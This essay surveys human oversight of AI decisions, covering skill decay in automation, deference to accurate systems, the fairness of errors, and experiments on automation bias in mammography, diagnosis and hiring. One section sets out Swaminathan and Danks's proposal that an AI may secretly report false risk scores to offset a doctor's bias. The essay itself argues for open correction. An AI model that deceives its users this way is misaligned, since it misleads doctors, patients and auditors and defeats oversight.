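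Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer uses. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Yet she takes over when the process is behaving abnormally and she needs more skill than usual. She also needs knowledge of the plant. People develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they seldom use it. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have them.

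Even an operator who has kept all her old skills may not know what the plant is doing when she has to intervene. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A monitor who has to act within seconds can't prepare this way.

People also cannot simply watch more carefully. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

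Bainbridge's most radical point is that the monitor may have "an impossible task". If managers installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has no better standard for judging its decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* finds the same irony in medical AI, where people must oversee a system meant to overcome their own imperfections. The argument does not always hold, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A radiologist who would have overlooked a faint tumour may recognise it once the software marks it, and she may know that a suspicious shadow is a surgical scar. But the argument does apply where the AI relies on patterns that she cannot see even when someone points them out.

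Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly during each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training must also teach general strategies. When a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks nobody should build the plant. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training.

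Bainbridge's evidence comes from industrial control, and some of it transfers poorly to office and clinical work. A mammogram does not change while a radiologist reads it, so she does not have to keep track of an ongoing process. Work with AI agents is closer to industrial control, because a person who takes over a long task must first work out what the agent has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and adds the risk of "upskilling inhibition", meaning that people who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may not develop the skills themselves.

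### The price of a human reserve

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model the final irony mathematically. In the model, an organisation uses an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and decides how much practice and training to give its human checkers, who lose skill without it. In a simulation with a relatively weak checker, the organisation detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With a much better checker, it detects 99.3 per cent in normal operation but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails, because it has stopped giving its staff routine practice.

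The model assumes that nobody is complacent. The organisation foresees the loss of skill, bears the full cost of errors and chooses the policy with the lowest overall cost. Averaged over good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the better checker and 15.0 per cent with the weaker one. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 per cent if it normally uses the better checker and 23.0 per cent if it normally uses the weaker one. Someone who wants the best average result should choose the better checker and accept that people will detect fewer errors during interruptions. Someone who thinks non-maleficence requires a minimum level of protection at all times should insist on more practice, even though it costs more than it saves on average. In the simulation, guaranteeing that people could detect at least half of all errors during an interruption adds about 15 per cent to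 the cost.

A promise to retrain staff after a failure does not provide this protection. If skill declines by 10 per cent per period and new training takes four periods to work, the organisation must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs. Regulators of some dangerous work therefore require practice in advance. American reactor operators, for example, must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status.

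The model's main result depends on human skill becoming less useful as the checker improves, and Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expertise more valuable instead. The organisation might also use a second automated checker as a reserve instead of people, or suspend the service until the first checker recovers. A hospital can postpone routine screening for a week but not an emergency scan, so it has a stronger reason to keep people in practice for emergency scans.

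An organisation has less reason to maintain a reserve if other people suffer from its errors. In Gan and Gan's model, with a checker of intermediate quality, detection at the start of an interruption falls from 50 to 23 per cent when the organisation bears only 30 per cent of the harm. Liability can partly correct this, but an organisation that pays for all the harm may still choose a smaller reserve than a minimum standard would require.

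### Deferring to a better system

Bainbridge's argument applies when the system fails. When the system works, a person who overrides it may cause harm if it is better at the task than they are. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma detection, describes a prima facie duty to base treatment on the most accurate information available. Doctors who regard an AI as the expert will find it hard to justify ignoring it. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* warns that confirmation bias, which leads doctors to accept the AI only when it agrees with them, can be as dangerous as automation bias.

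Withholding a better AI system and overriding it are different wrongs. A hospital that never buys the system fails to provide a benefit. A doctor who overrides a correct recommendation, even in good faith, makes the patient worse off than if the doctor had followed it, which falls under non-maleficence. The distinction may not matter to the patient, who goes without the right treatment either way.

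*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the track-record argument for complete deference. The argument is that if an authority is reliably better than you at reaching the truth, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, because giving your own view some weight moves the answer towards the less reliable source.

Lange rejects this for several reasons. The AI may have missed something the user knows, but its record makes her more inclined to assume it has already taken everything into account. It also shows none of the hesitation or faulty reasoning that might expose a human expert's mistake. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons. The track-record argument also leaves out the value of independent evidence, even from a weaker source. The cautious reviewer in the signal-detection example improved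 on the better AI's accuracy because she intervened only when her evidence was strong.

Lange proposes that users treat an AI's output as one weighty reason among others. Lange holds that they should defer to the AI by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference if the case falls outside the field the AI was validated for, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they have evidence the AI may not have considered.

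The AI is more likely to be wrong in cases that meet these conditions, and the error formula shows that reviewing only those cases can reduce errors even when reviewing every case would add them. Suppose that 300 of the better AI's 500 errors in 10,000 cases fall among 1,000 cases that meet one of Lange's conditions. The original reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 4 per cent of correct decisions. If she reviews everything, the error rate rises from 5 to 5.8 per cent. If she reviews only those 1,000 cases, she corrects 180 errors and wrongly overrides 28 correct decisions, and the overall rate falls to about 3.5 per cent. Bastani and Cachon reach a similar conclusion about incentives. They find that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which work to check.

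However, the reviewer herself decides whether a condition holds. A doctor who distrusts the software can nearly always name something it might not have considered, and if the software is opaque, she cannot find out whether it did. A hospital could reduce this problem by defining the conditions in advance and comparing overrides with patients' later outcomes.

Some writers would go further and remove the reviewer. In an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding physicians to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their prediction that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. It also reports that most of the supporting evidence comes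 from simulated cases, and that two of the four have commercial interests in medical AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. That is a good reason to keep doctors in medicine, but not a reason for them to overrule a more accurate diagnosis. Even if doctors make an AI's decisions worse on average, they might not do so if they reviewed fewer cases and overrode it less readily.

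Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law will require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably superior. They want to change the law so that physicians keep a meaningful role, partly because they are concerned about the long-term quality of diagnosis. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, holds that doctors have a duty to rely on a statistically superior AI only if their institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to make an informed judgement in the particular case.

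### Who suffers the errors

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Justice therefore requires asking who suffers the errors, who gets human attention, and who does the dull work of checking.

Suppose that the AI with a 5 per cent error rate is wrong in 4 per cent of cases for nine-tenths of patients and 14 per cent for the remaining tenth, perhaps because its training data included few people like them. If the original reviewer checks everyone, the majority's error rate rises from 4 to 5.4 per cent while the minority's falls from 14 to 9 per cent. A hospital that wanted only to minimise total errors would abolish the review, but one that prioritised the worst-served patients might keep it. The hospital could also have the reviewer check only the minority's cases, which would lower the overall error rate to 4.5 per cent and narrow the gap between the groups.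 It would then need to know each group's error rate and find a way to sort patients without stigmatising them.

This assumes that the reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in both groups. If she catches only 20 per cent of the errors that affect the minority, her review raises their error rate from 14 to 14.6 per cent. Human review can therefore add a second bias to the first. Records from courts and public agencies can show whether overrides favour some groups.

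Banning every biased system would not be just either, because the people who would do the work instead may be more biased. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, cite a proposal by Muyskens and colleagues that would permit a biased AI tool if it reduces the influence of bias, even if overall inequality grows, or if it brings significant benefits to all groups, even if some benefit more than others. Under the second test, a hospital could adopt the AI in the example if the minority's error rate had previously been 20 per cent. If the rate had been 10 per cent, the AI would fail this test because it would leave the minority worse off while everyone else benefited.

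### Compensating for a biased reviewer

An AI might be able to correct for a human's bias. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, consider a doctor who wants to perform interesting operations and therefore judges patients to be sicker than they are. An AI that learns from the accuracy of the final diagnosis, which it reaches jointly with the doctor, will learn to report that these patients are less sick than they are. For example, if a patient's risk score should be 40 and the doctor habitually adds 15, the AI learns to report 25. It learns to mislead her without being programmed to, because it is rewarded for the team's result while she pursues a different goal.

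The objection is that this manipulates the doctor and interferes with her autonomy, since she believes she is making her own decision from honest information. Swaminathan and Danks accept that compensation infringes autonomy but argue that it can still be permissible. The usual arguments about paternalism do not apply, because the benefit goes to the patient and not to the doctor. They propose conditions that are together sufficient:

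- There is good evidence that the doctor's values harm someone.
- There is reason to believe that a reasonable person in that position would consent to the compensation if told in advance.
- The goal it serves is achievable and morally much weightier than the doctor's own.
- The AI compensates no more than necessary.
- It actively minimises the negative effects.

They add that nobody should use deception if there is another way to reach the goal, though they think other methods of reducing bias have failed in many fields.

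The patient's claim outweighs the doctor's in this example, but secret compensation also misleads people who have done nothing wrong. If the patient takes her records to another doctor, he will see a score of 25 and may undertreat her. An auditor cannot tell a deliberate distortion from a malfunction, which defeats explicability. The original doctor may notice that she is operating less often and raise her estimates, leading the AI to lower its scores further. Swaminathan and Danks recognise this risk of escalation, and the risk that a doctor who discovers the compensation may reject the system altogether.

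Open correction avoids most of these problems. The hospital could show the doctor how often she recommends surgery compared with her colleagues, or require a second opinion when her recommendation differs greatly from the AI's. She might resent either measure, but she would know about it and could contest it.

### Who gets human attention

Giving everyone more human attention can make a system less just, as compensation claims from former gold miners in Southern Africa show. Many miners developed silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, or tuberculosis, which silicosis makes more likely. South African law required a radiologist and a four-person medical panel to assess every claim. Spiegel, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *Using Artificial Intelligence for High-Volume Identification of Silicosis and Tuberculosis*, report an average monthly backlog of more than 12,000 claims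 in 2019. Between April 2019 and October 2020, the average delay from medical examination to certification was 577 days. Fewer than 28 per cent of claims were eligible, so the panels spent most of their time on claims that led to no payment while eligible claimants, many of them poor, waited.

Spiegel and colleagues tested whether software that reads chest X-rays could sort the claims. In the first trial, which used carefully selected X-rays, the best program correctly identified 98.2 per cent of images with silicosis or tuberculosis and 98.2 per cent of those without. In a second trial, with images from field screening and different expert readers, these figures fell to 90.1 and 80.3 per cent.

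That drop matters if the software can reject claims. As a rough illustration, suppose that 2,800 of 10,000 claimants have visible disease. At the accuracy of the second trial, the software would correctly clear about 5,800 of the 7,200 healthy claimants but wrongly clear about 280 sick ones. Advocates for the miners feared this kind of error. Spiegel and colleagues therefore recommend setting the software to minimise missed disease, even though that means more false alarms, and using it to decide how much human assessment a claim needs instead of who gets compensation. People would then still look at the claim of a sick miner whose X-ray the software misread.

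The compensation agency also reduced human involvement without AI. It set up two-person panels for simpler claims, and these panels could pass potentially compensable cases of permanent disease to the full panel. Early results suggested that this was reducing the backlog. The five-person rule was therefore part of the problem, with or without software, and comparing AI only with that rule makes AI look more necessary than it is.

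In places that have no radiologist, requiring a specialist to read every X-ray taken to screen for tuberculosis and silicosis may mean that nobody reads them. Spiegel and colleagues suggest that software could help primary-care workers screen patients and improve their skills. They also argue that leaving available technology unused can maintain inequality when markets and public institutions neglect poor communities.

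The objection that this creates a two-tier system, in which rich patients get doctors and poor ones get software, is sound if the software becomes an excuse never to train or hire radiologists. But it does not justify refusing the software to people who currently have no one to read their X-rays, unless it is so inaccurate that they would be better off without it. Access also depends on price. Public bodies may supply the X-rays that companies use to train their programs and then be unable to afford the result. Spiegel and colleagues compare this to a drug that is too expensive for the people who took part in its trials, and recommend agreeing on a reasonable price before sharing the data.

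Better access would not guarantee that the software is equally accurate for women. Women make up less than 10 per cent of the high-risk mining workforce and had filed less than 2 per cent of the silicosis and tuberculosis claims in the database, so Spiegel and colleagues call for tests of whether the software works as well on women's X-rays as on men's. Until those tests are done, there is a case for giving women's claims more human attention than men's.

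### Who does the checking

Overseeing AI is also work that someone has to do. Bankins and Formosa understand justice as the fair distribution of AI's burdens as well as its benefits, and monitoring is one of those burdens. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", because it gives people no chance to develop the skills that the responsibility demands. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

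The boredom may also affect people's health. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study in which operators who had more control over a process reported less stress and better health. The study found only correlations, so healthier workers may simply have had better jobs. Even so, an employer that adds human review to protect its customers should weigh the effects on the reviewers against that benefit.

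Higher pay can make the burden fairer. Bankins and Formosa note that some workers may be willing to accept less meaningful work in return for more income or leisure, and Bastani and Cachon's model gives employers a practical reason to pay for vigilance. But pay will not keep reviewers competent if they never do the work they check. Sharing the reviewing among people who also handle cases themselves would spread the boredom and maintain their skills. This would cost more than hiring separate, low-paid checkers, and patients or customers who benefit from the review could reasonably bear part of the extra cost.

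## Experiments in which people follow wrong or biased AI advice

### Planting the errors

Researchers can't easily measure what share of an AI's errors a reviewer catches in ordinary work, because usually nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. In experiments, they instead take cases with known answers, attach correct advice to some and incorrect advice to others, and record what people decide.

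In some experiments, everyone sees both sound and faulty advice, and the researchers compare each person's accuracy with each kind. In others, they randomly assign people to one kind or the other, so that the groups should otherwise be alike. Either design shows how much people's accuracy depends on the system's. To show that wrong advice is worse than no advice, the researchers also need people to judge the same cases without AI. That comparison matters most for non-maleficence. If a doctor using the software misses a tumour that she would have found alone, the software contributed to the harm, but if she would have missed it anyway, the software only failed to help her.

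Researchers must also decide what counts as automation bias, since a wrong answer after wrong advice may be the person's own mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, a wrong answer counted as automation bias only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

Such experiments can refute the assumption that a competent person in the loop will catch the AI's mistakes, but they cannot show how often a particular hospital's staff will miss them. To get enough data from a short session, researchers make the AI wrong in perhaps 30 or 50 per cent of cases. People may grow suspicious of a system that errs so often, in which case the experiment understates how much they would trust a more accurate one. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Participants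 know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, and a session of six or fifty cases is too short for them to learn a system's weaknesses or become complacent about it.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of breast images that helps doctors choose the next step. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each image and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

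| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right (standard deviation) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) |

All three drops were statistically significant. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

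The AI was wrong in 30 per cent of the 40 test cases. Applying the error formula to the rates in the table, review by the very experienced readers would leave about 28.7 per cent of cases wrong, slightly better than accepting every suggestion. Review by the inexperienced readers would leave about 38 per cent wrong, because they corrected few errors and changed a fifth of the correct suggestions. This rough calculation suggests that an inexperienced reader's approval may add nothing to safety, even when the system is poor.

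Inexperienced readers followed the AI significantly more than either of the other groups did when it suggested too high a category. In practice, such errors would mostly harm healthy women, who would undergo needless tests, rather than women with cancer.

All the radiologists in this experiment read the mammograms with AI, so it cannot show how they would have done alone. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. The review concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

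Two smaller experiments do compare people's performance with and without AI. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. These were errors of omission, which a programme would miss if it counted only how often staff accept false alarms.

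*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested errors of commission instead. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3 per cent when they read the same scans without AI. The figure for moderately experienced readers was 46.7 per cent with AI and 60.0 per cent without. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3 per cent both times.

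The experts in this study resisted the kind of error that misled experts in the mammography experiment. The difference may be due to chance, since both studies had so few experts, or aneurysms may be easier to check. The advantage of experienced doctors over inexperienced ones is more consistent. A hospital that assigns its least experienced doctors to check the AI, because checking looks like the easier job, is therefore likely to get less protection from AI errors than it expects.

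### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

If people follow wrong AI advice because they are inexperienced with AI, training might solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

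Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave 22 physicians the chatbot's unaltered recommendations and gave the other 22 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to the medical publication NEJM Clinician.

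Without knowing which group each answer came from, three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1 per cent in the flawed-advice group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Both comparisons cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, the overall score on them fell by about 28 points.

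The physicians did not have to use the chatbot and had learned to doubt it, so the result suggests that a training certificate does not prove effective oversight. Training may still have helped. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done much worse. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect good advice helping one group rather than bad advice hurting the other.

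*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct ones greatly improved it. Both effects come from the same habit of trusting the advice, so a remedy that makes people distrust all advice would also remove the benefit of correct recommendations.

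Automation bias may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, replacing the software with a trusted senior colleague would not remove the problem, although a colleague is unlikely to repeat the same error across thousands of cases.

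### Reliance under time pressure

In a trial like the one in Pakistan, people read a recommendation and then accept or reject it. Much work with current AI tools has no single output to accept or reject. A programmer may ask for a plan, paste in some code, test it and ask for changes. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliance by the share of the work that the tool saves. If a person takes n steps with AI and an average user would have needed m steps without it, the score is (m − n)/m. Someone who takes 12 steps instead of an estimated 20 scores 0.4.

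Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 experienced freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Developers with less time delegated more subtasks and reused more of the AI's output directly. Cruder measures, such as the share of AI-written code in the final product, did not differ reliably between the groups.

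After the task, the developers answered questions about how their own code worked. Those who had offloaded more work to the AI generally understood their code less, which matters if they later have to fix it. A few offloaded fairly heavily but still understood their code well, and they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. Heavy use of AI is therefore not necessarily over-reliance. The experiment also shows that the deadlines employers set affect how much people rely on AI.

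### Better advice, less effort

Bastani and Cachon's model predicts that people become harder to keep vigilant as an AI improves. *AI and ethics* (2024), an article from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, describes a 2022 test of a similar idea by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters review 44 CVs and gave a random subset of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality.

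In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with a better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with a worse AI. They also spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved.

Better advice produces worse decisions only when people lose more through inattention than they gain from the improvement. For example, if an AI errs in 25 per cent of cases, and an alert recruiter corrects 60 per cent of those errors but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct recommendations, 13.75 per cent of her decisions are wrong. If a better AI errs in 15 per cent of cases, but she relaxes, corrects only 10 per cent of its errors and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of its correct recommendations, 14.35 per cent are wrong.

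This finding does not extend to highly accurate AI. If the AI erred in 2 per cent of cases and the recruiter accepted all its advice, only 2 per cent of the decisions would be wrong, far fewer than in either result above. Better AI is therefore most likely to do harm when it is accurate enough that people become less alert but still makes enough errors to need their scrutiny. ICAEW rejects deliberately using a less reliable system where accuracy is critical, as in financial reporting, and recommends standard controls such as reconciling AI output with invoices. These checks depend less on a reviewer's alertness, because a mismatch between two figures is visible even to someone who didn't expect one.

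### Discriminatory systems with human overseers

Wrong advice is also a matter of justice when the errors fall on particular groups. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they would repay money entrusted to them. They then trained models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.

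Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic AI. The professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had actually performed. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

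The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally readily. Without AI, they had favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, reversed it. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Human oversight therefore did not filter out the generic AI's discrimination. In this experiment, choosing a fairer system did more for gender equality than having someone oversee an unfair one.

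The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory version. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People can show both, by ignoring most of a system's recommendations but still letting the rest shift their choices towards what it recommends.

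Interviews with 13 participants suggest why a warning about discrimination had so little effect. Participants saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

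*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a résumé experiment in which people followed biased advice much more closely. The researchers recruited 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant completed up to four rounds, with four minutes per round to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The applicants were all men, and their names and club memberships signalled whether they were white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had checked beforehand that the competing work histories were of similar quality.

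Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates without AI or with neutral recommendations. When simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Some of the simulated biases matched those of real language models, which on average favoured white over Black applicants in about 83 per cent of recommendations. Others were more extreme or ran in the opposite direction, and participants closely followed the recommendations in every version.

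Kyra Wilson told the trade publication HR Dive that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". The results suggest that people did little to resist even fairly obvious bias, since the most extreme systems recommended applicants from only one group for a given job.

Because the applicants were equally qualified, participants could follow the AI's advice without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment therefore does not show that people would reject a clearly better applicant on the AI's advice. In real shortlisting, however, many applicants are about equally good, and consistently breaking ties by race is enough to exclude a group. The European professionals may have deferred less because they had received a warning and saw each applicant's characteristics graded separately.

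### Advice that fits a stereotype

A more specific worry is selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it otherwise. An AI that made equal numbers of errors for every group could then produce unequal outcomes, because reviewers would correct the errors that hurt some groups but not those that hurt others.

In three linked experiments, researchers showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with members of the public, they found no automation bias. They again found none in the second, in which they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively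 stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it did not replicate the selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The researchers suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The earlier finding may also have been due to chance, or may apply only to the public.

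The hiring experiments give selective adherence limited support. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed recommendations that contradicted racial stereotypes as well as those that confirmed them, and neither their implicit associations nor their stated beliefs about race and status made a detectable difference. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals' own preferences affected their choices by the same amount whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. An AI that shared a professional's prejudice would still make a discriminatory choice more likely, because both would favor the same candidate, though working with AI did not strengthen the prejudice itself.

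Of the two dangers to justice, ordinary adherence to a biased system therefore has stronger evidence behind it. It is also easier for an organisation to address, because testing one system for bias is more practical than testing everyone who uses it for prejudice.

### Whether explanations help

In the European experiment, professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair system, even though the interface showed them that it gave applicants a plus for being male and a minus for being female. Because the interface displayed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, the experiment indirectly tested one argument for explicability, that people who can see a system's reasons can reject the bad ones. People can see that a reason is unacceptable and still lack the motive or authority to act on that knowledge.

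Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested the effect of explanations with 101 American radiologists and 20 difficult cases. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The researchers left in the model's own errors and added none.

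Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and the ranked list 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0), so neither had a clear effect.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give this little support. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations adopted a wrong diagnosis in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those given only the diagnosis. With the ranked list of diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first entry in 63 per cent of cases when the justification was correct and 80 per cent when the justification was also wrong. The list seems to have made its first entry more persuasive, although it should have encouraged doctors to consider alternatives.

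The step-by-step format may have helped partly because its advice was more accurate, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned in steps and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step explanations. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, but this restriction also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

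Explanations also take time to check. The step-by-step output averaged 189 words and the ranked list 209, about three times the length of the diagnosis alone. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations were more valuable on difficult tasks and over-reliance was less likely on easy ones. These results suggest that people check when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that users defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

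Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis may take almost as much reasoning as reaching one. Many explanations of AI predictions are approximations that a second program computes afterward, and different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same prediction. Even a doctor who checks such an explanation carefully may learn little about why the system reached its answer.

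### Remedies and their costs

In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is in each output, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a version of the first suggestion in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design partly resembled that of the earlier literacy trial, but both groups saw the errors.

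The treatment group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be substantial or very small. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from this trial.

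The traffic light prompts people to think and also shows them how other models assessed the answer. That should work well on errors that researchers inserted by hand, since there is little reason to expect other models to make the same ones. However, several models may make the same natural error, and a green light would then make a wrong answer more convincing. False warnings may also lead doctors to override correct advice.

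Wilson and colleagues tried a remedy for biased advice. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as race and status, before they screened résumés. Taking the test made them 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for a job. The test is easy to administer, but it shifts choices towards particular applicants and does not necessarily make people better at noticing a biased system. If the AI already favoured those applicants, the test could push people further towards its bias.

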